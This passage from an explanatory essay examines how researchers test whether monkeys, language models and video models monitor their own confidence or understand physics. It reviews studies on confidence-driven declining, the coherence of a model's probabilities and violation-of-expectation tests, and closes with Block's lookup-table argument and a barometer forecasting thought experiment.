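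Researchers usually respond to such explanations by changing the cues and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, moved monkeys from one task to another and withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials, then gave it in a rearranged order. The monkeys couldn't match a reward to any particular trial, yet they still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, answered that simple reinforcement learning could explain this too.

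*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes a different objection from Peter Carruthers and his co-authors, who think that an animal in these experiments may be weighing risks, or reacting to a feeling of anxiety or curiosity, without being aware that it is uncertain. Transfer tests don't rule out this explanation, because an animal could feel anxious about a new task as easily as an old one. Josef Perner describes the general difficulty as the gap between being in a state and knowing that one is in it.

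Subias and colleagues nevertheless report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own thinking, and that low-level associative learning can't explain all the results. One reason is that apes look for information flexibly. If an ape has not seen which tube holds the food, it tends to bend down and look inside before choosing. When looking takes more effort, apes look less often when they don't need to, but still look when they do. Hampton (2019) also concluded that some monkey metacognition appears to be introspective.

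Beran and Friedlein's *Monkey Judgments of Memory* describes an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues in which monkeys bet more on their memory of pictures that were easier to see, although they remembered those pictures no better. So a confidence signal can control a decision without being a good guide to accuracy. The dispute was also only about whether the animals monitored themselves, and nobody took the dolphin's use of the third paddle as evidence that it understood sound.

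### Whether language models use their confidence

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave language models a version of the third paddle. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The experiment had four phases. The table gives results for GPT-4o in every phase except phase 3, which used Gemma because it requires access to a model's internal activity.

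| Phase | Set-up | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model must choose one of the four answers | 63.7% right |
| 2 | It may also decline | declined 56.6%, and got 69.1% of the others right |
| 3 | As in phase 2, but the researchers alter its internal activity | declined between 66.5% and 7.0%, depending on the alteration |
| 4 | It must decline if its confidence is below a stated threshold | the threshold and its phase 1 confidence had about equal influence |

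The main measure of confidence was the temperature-scaled probability of the model's chosen answer in phase 1. The model couldn't decline in that phase, so the measure couldn't simply reflect a decision to decline. An increase of 0.1 in confidence made GPT-4o about 12 percentage points less likely to decline in phase 2.

A model could produce this pattern by using public cues, as the dolphin may have. Kumaran and colleagues therefore measured three such cues. They estimated each question's difficulty by running GPT-4o on it 20 times with the answers in different positions. They also measured how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and summarised the question's wording and topic as ten numbers. When they put these cues and confidence into one statistical model, confidence had roughly ten times the influence of any other predictor.

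This is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't just decline questions that look hard. But the control for content was fairly weak, because the ten numbers it used captured only 23% of the variation in the full numerical description of the questions. Confidence alone also left most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions unexplained.

For phase 3, the researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated the average difference in its activity between those it answered with high confidence and those it answered with low confidence. They then added this difference to Gemma's activity on 500 new questions, or subtracted it. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without this change, 66.5% when they pushed its activity hardest towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed it hardest towards high confidence. As it declined fewer questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered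 fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes, attributed 67.1% of the change to a shift of probability from declining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability and so declined exactly when "decline" beat the best real answer. The measured shift is the change in the gap between those two probabilities, so it was almost bound to explain much of the result. Gemma also gave declining less probability on the high-confidence questions than on the low-confidence ones (0.12 against 0.27), so the alteration may partly have pushed it directly towards or away from declining.

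Phase 4 doesn't have this problem, because the researchers changed only the instructions. GPT-4o followed them loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of about 46% it was as likely to decline as to answer.

The researchers also measured verbal confidence. They showed each model its own phase 1 answer and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Verbal confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two were only loosely correlated (0.3 to 0.4). Yet in all four models, verbal confidence helped predict when the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probability. Like the monkeys that bet on clear pictures, the models seem to act partly on a signal that isn't especially accurate.

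Kumaran and colleagues decoded both measures from Gemma's activity just before it answered. They take this to mean that a richer internal state underlies both, though they say the results don't prove that the model evaluates its own answers in a separate, second-order process. They found no sign that Gemma had private information about whether it was right beyond what its confidence contained.

So these models have an internal state that varies with how sure they are and helps determine whether they answer. This gives confidence part of the functional role it has in people. It is more than Machine B had, because its place in the printed list affected only its forecast. It remains unclear what the models' confidence is based on. A model might be sure of an answer because the name looks familiar beside the name of the award, which would be ordinary pattern completion. Knowing who won an award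 also involves little understanding, since it is a single fact that a model either has or lacks. Even if a model always declined when it lacked the fact, that would show only that it can tell which facts it has.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

A system that has an internal model of a case should be able to answer several questions about it consistently. Calibration doesn't require this. Suppose half of the claims in a set are true, and a system always says 0.5 when asked for the probability that a claim is true. When asked for the probability that a claim is false, it says 0.9 for half of the claims, of which 90% are false, and 0.1 for the rest, of which 10% are false. It is perfectly calibrated on both questions, but its two probabilities for any one claim add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1. Someone who took 0.5 and 0.9 as fair prices could pay £1.40 for two tickets, one worth £1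 if the claim is true and the other if it is false. They would lose 40p because only one ticket could pay out.

Probabilities that avoid such contradictions are coherent. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether a model trained for calibration also gives coherent answers. The model was Jev, from the company TypeSafe, which returns a probability instead of text. The paper compared it with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open language model. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of them correct. In some items, the labels were that a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

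For each label X, with Y and Z as the other two, the researchers asked for the probability that the label was X, that it was not X, and that it was either Y or Z. They also asked once which of the three applied. Probability theory then requires, among other things, that

P(X) + P(not X) = 1

P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) = 1

P(Y or Z) = P(not X)

Anyone can check these equations without knowing the right label.

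| | Jev | Qwen, from token probabilities | Qwen, from stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between P(X) + P(not X) and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Said "no" to both X and not X, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Said "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Average of P(X) + P(Y) + P(Z) | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev was the most coherent, but its average gap was still about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. Its main fault was giving single labels an average probability of 0.380, when coherence requires 1/3. This is also a calibration error, because each label is correct a third of the time on average. Asking Jev only which label applied wouldn't have revealed the error, because its probabilities for that question always add up to 1.

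Qwen's mistakes were stranger. When the question was whether one sentence follows from another, its token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "it does" and 0.42 for "it does not". These should sum to 1, so it is hard to say what the model believes. Its stated probabilities were much more coherent, and when they were wrong they tended to sum to more than 1. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how the probabilities are read off the model. Li and colleagues also didn't test rewordings that keep the logic the same. These may also matter, because Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average between "not X" and "Y or Z", two phrasings of the same event.

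People also give incoherent probabilities, even for subjects they understand well. When psychologists ask them to judge three or more exhaustive possibilities separately, their answers tend to add up to more than 1, as Jev's do. So incoherence can't rule out understanding, and coherence doesn't demonstrate it either, since a system that gives every label 1/3 passes all of these checks without reading the question. The checks are most useful for showing that a probability depends on how someone asked for it, which is a reason not to treat it as the system's view of the case.

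### Impossible events on video

Physics is a better subject than awards for testing understanding, because a few principles cover many new situations. Researchers have borrowed the violation-of-expectation test, which psychologists use with infants. They show a video model an ordinary event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears, and see which gives the larger prediction error.

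Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this with V-JEPA, a model from Meta. V-JEPA turns video into an internal representation and learns to predict the representation of parts it can't see. The researchers define its surprise as

error = distance(predicted representation, actual representation)

They calculate this number themselves, as psycholinguists do with surprisal, so it doesn't show that anything in the model registers the impossible event.

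V-JEPA's error was larger on the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Chance is 50%, and untrained copies of the network and a model that predicts pixels came much closer to it. Garrido and colleagues concluded that V-JEPA had acquired an understanding of intuitive physics from watching videos. But V-JEPA did not do significantly better than an untrained network on collisions or colour constancy in GRASP, or on whether solid objects block one another in GRASP or InfLevel.

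A video model can get such tests right by detecting something that merely tends to accompany the impossible event. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) guards against this, as the original IntPhys did, by using videos in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way, and it either bounces off course or carries straight on. The two impossible videos are the one in which the ball carries straight on despite the brick and the one in which it changes course with no brick there. A model that responds only to the ball's path will therefore be right half the time.

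| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

People score far higher than models on IntPhys 2, whereas Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did at least as well as people on the original IntPhys. The new videos are more realistic and hide objects for longer, which probably explains much of the drop in V-JEPA's score. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports somewhat higher scores, between about 55% and 68%, from training simple classifiers on the internal activity of newer video generators and several other networks. Those scores measure what information a network contains rather than its prediction error. Gemini 2.5 Flash is several generations old, so its score is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

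The error itself is also open to doubt. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plots it frame by frame for several versions of V-JEPA. The curves for the possible and impossible videos look much alike, even in a pair that every version classified correctly, so a small amount of noise could determine which video has the higher average error.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, found a more basic problem. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening in it. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. They gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames, and it predicted the rest.

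| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | possible, higher error | impossible, lower error |
| Opening | impossible, higher error | possible, lower error |

The average error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. A researcher who tested only the opening would have concluded that V-JEPA 2 understands support, while one who tested only the platform would have concluded that it expects balls to fall through solid objects.

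Hristov and colleagues also chose an error threshold on separate videos and used it to label new ones as possible or impossible. The labels were right 53.9% of the time overall, with 80.7% accuracy over the opening and 27.1% over the platform. The threshold wrongly labelled about 69% of the possible videos as impossible. In another experiment, they froze ordinary clips by repeating a single frame. A smaller version of V-JEPA 2 usually had a higher error on the frozen clips than on the originals, although a still scene breaks no law of physics.

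The same caution applies to *LeWorldModel* (2026), which reports that a newer model's error rises when an object jumps to a random place. Hristov and colleagues found that this model's error rises, as it should, when they give it the wrong action, but also when they change an object's colour.

A simple classifier applied to V-JEPA 2's internal activity distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 about 58% of the time, so the network contains a little information that its error doesn't reliably reflect. The results therefore don't show that V-JEPA 2 lacks physical knowledge, but they do show that a high error alone is not good evidence of a violated physical expectation. To support that inference, a researcher has to swap which outcome is impossible while keeping the motion the same, as in both sets of videos, which is another form of the transfer test from the animal experiments.

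### Block's lookup table

Each of these tests improves on the last by taking away a cue, but Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that, at least in principle, no test of behaviour alone could prove understanding.

Block imagined a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into an hour, so a large enough team could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. A machine stores the list. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one, and types its next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as the people who wrote the list, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, because all it does is search.

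The machine can pass every test in this section that is based only on answers. The people who wrote its list of answers could have included calibrated probabilities, declined the right questions and kept all the numbers coherent. They could also have worked out what happens when a child pushes a barometer needle. More transfer tests wouldn't help, however many there were, because the list already covers any test that fits into an hour.

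Tests that intervene inside a system, by contrast, can help show whether it looks up its replies in a list. If an engineer changes one line of the list, the machine gives a different reply at one point in some conversations and behaves as before everywhere else. When Kumaran and colleagues pushed Gemma's activity in a single direction, Gemma's rate of declining changed across 500 questions they hadn't used to find that direction, so it isn't looking up a separate decision for each question.

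Critics of Block pointed out that nobody could build the machine, because the universe couldn't hold its list. Block replied that this doesn't matter to what intelligence is, but it matters a great deal to testing, because a list, like the clerk's tallies of coin flips, soon outgrows any real memory. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each couldn't hold even one bit for every possible sequence of 40 flips, so if it forecasts well after whichever one it is given, it isn't using a list.

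A model may have read a public test and its answers during training, so testers need questions that it can't have seen. Bordes and colleagues keep the answers to one part of IntPhys 2 secret for this reason. Generating questions by combining many parts also helps, because there are then far more possible questions than a model could have memorised.

A system that isn't a lookup table may still be completing patterns, because some patterns, such as "low barometer needle, rain", take almost no memory to store. Asking many new questions is a good way to expose memorised answers, but it may not expose a simple rule that happens to work on all of them. To detect such a rule, the tester has to find a case where the rule and the internal model give different answers.

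### Two forecasters with the same calibration curve

Suppose the air pressure is low on 40% of days. It rains on 60% of those days and on 10% of the others, so it rains on 30% of days overall. A barometer's needle always matches the pressure unless somebody interferes with it.

The needle forecaster follows a rule that gives a 0.6 probability of rain if the needle is low and 0.1 if it is high. The causal forecaster stores how often the pressure is low, how rain depends on pressure, and how the needle depends on pressure, and it calculates its forecast from these. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that both have seen the same number of days, so that their beliefs have the same evidence weight.

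On ordinary days they always give the same forecast, so their calibration curves and Brier scores are identical. They would also behave alike if they could decline to answer. Suppose a correct call of "rain" or "dry" earns 1 point and declining earns 0.7. When the needle is low, the best call is "rain", which is right 60% of the time, so both should decline. When it is high, "dry" is right 90% of the time, so both should answer. Both are also coherent if each one's probabilities for "rain" and "dry" add up to 1.

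Now the tester tosses a coin each morning and sets the needle low for heads and high for tails. Both forecasters receive a note saying so. The needle carries no information about the pressure, and it rains on 30% of days whether the needle is low or high.

| | Causal forecaster | Needle forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error on ordinary days | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score on ordinary days | 0.15 | 0.15 |
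| Declines when the needle is low | yes | yes |
| Forecast when the tester sets the needle low | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Forecast when the tester sets the needle high | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Calibration error on days with a set needle | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score on days with a set needle | 0.21 | 0.275 |

The intervention separates them at once. On these days the needle forecaster does worse than it would by saying 0.3 every time.

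Its designer could repair it by adding a third line, "say 0.3 if anyone has set the needle". The tester should then bring in a second barometer, leave it alone, and set only the first. If the untouched needle is low, the chance of rain is 0.6 again. The causal forecaster also gives 0.6, once its model includes the effect of pressure on both needles, but the repaired forecaster gives 0.3. It needs another line for this case, and more for each barometer that the tester adds. With ten barometers, any of which the tester may have set, there are 117,074 possible combinations of settings and readings, even though the untouched needles always agree.

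A better design would replace all those lines with one rule that ignores every needle someone has set, reads any of the others, and gives 0.3 if there are none. This forecaster passes every test so far. It also captures much of what the causal forecaster does, because its rule reflects the fact that setting a needle breaks its connection with the weather. Calling that mere pattern completion no longer seems reasonable.

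The tester can go further by sealing the room and pumping out some of the air. Every needle drops, although nobody has touched one, and the improved forecaster gives a probability of 0.6. The causal forecaster will make the same mistake unless its model distinguishes the air pressure in the room from the pressure outside.
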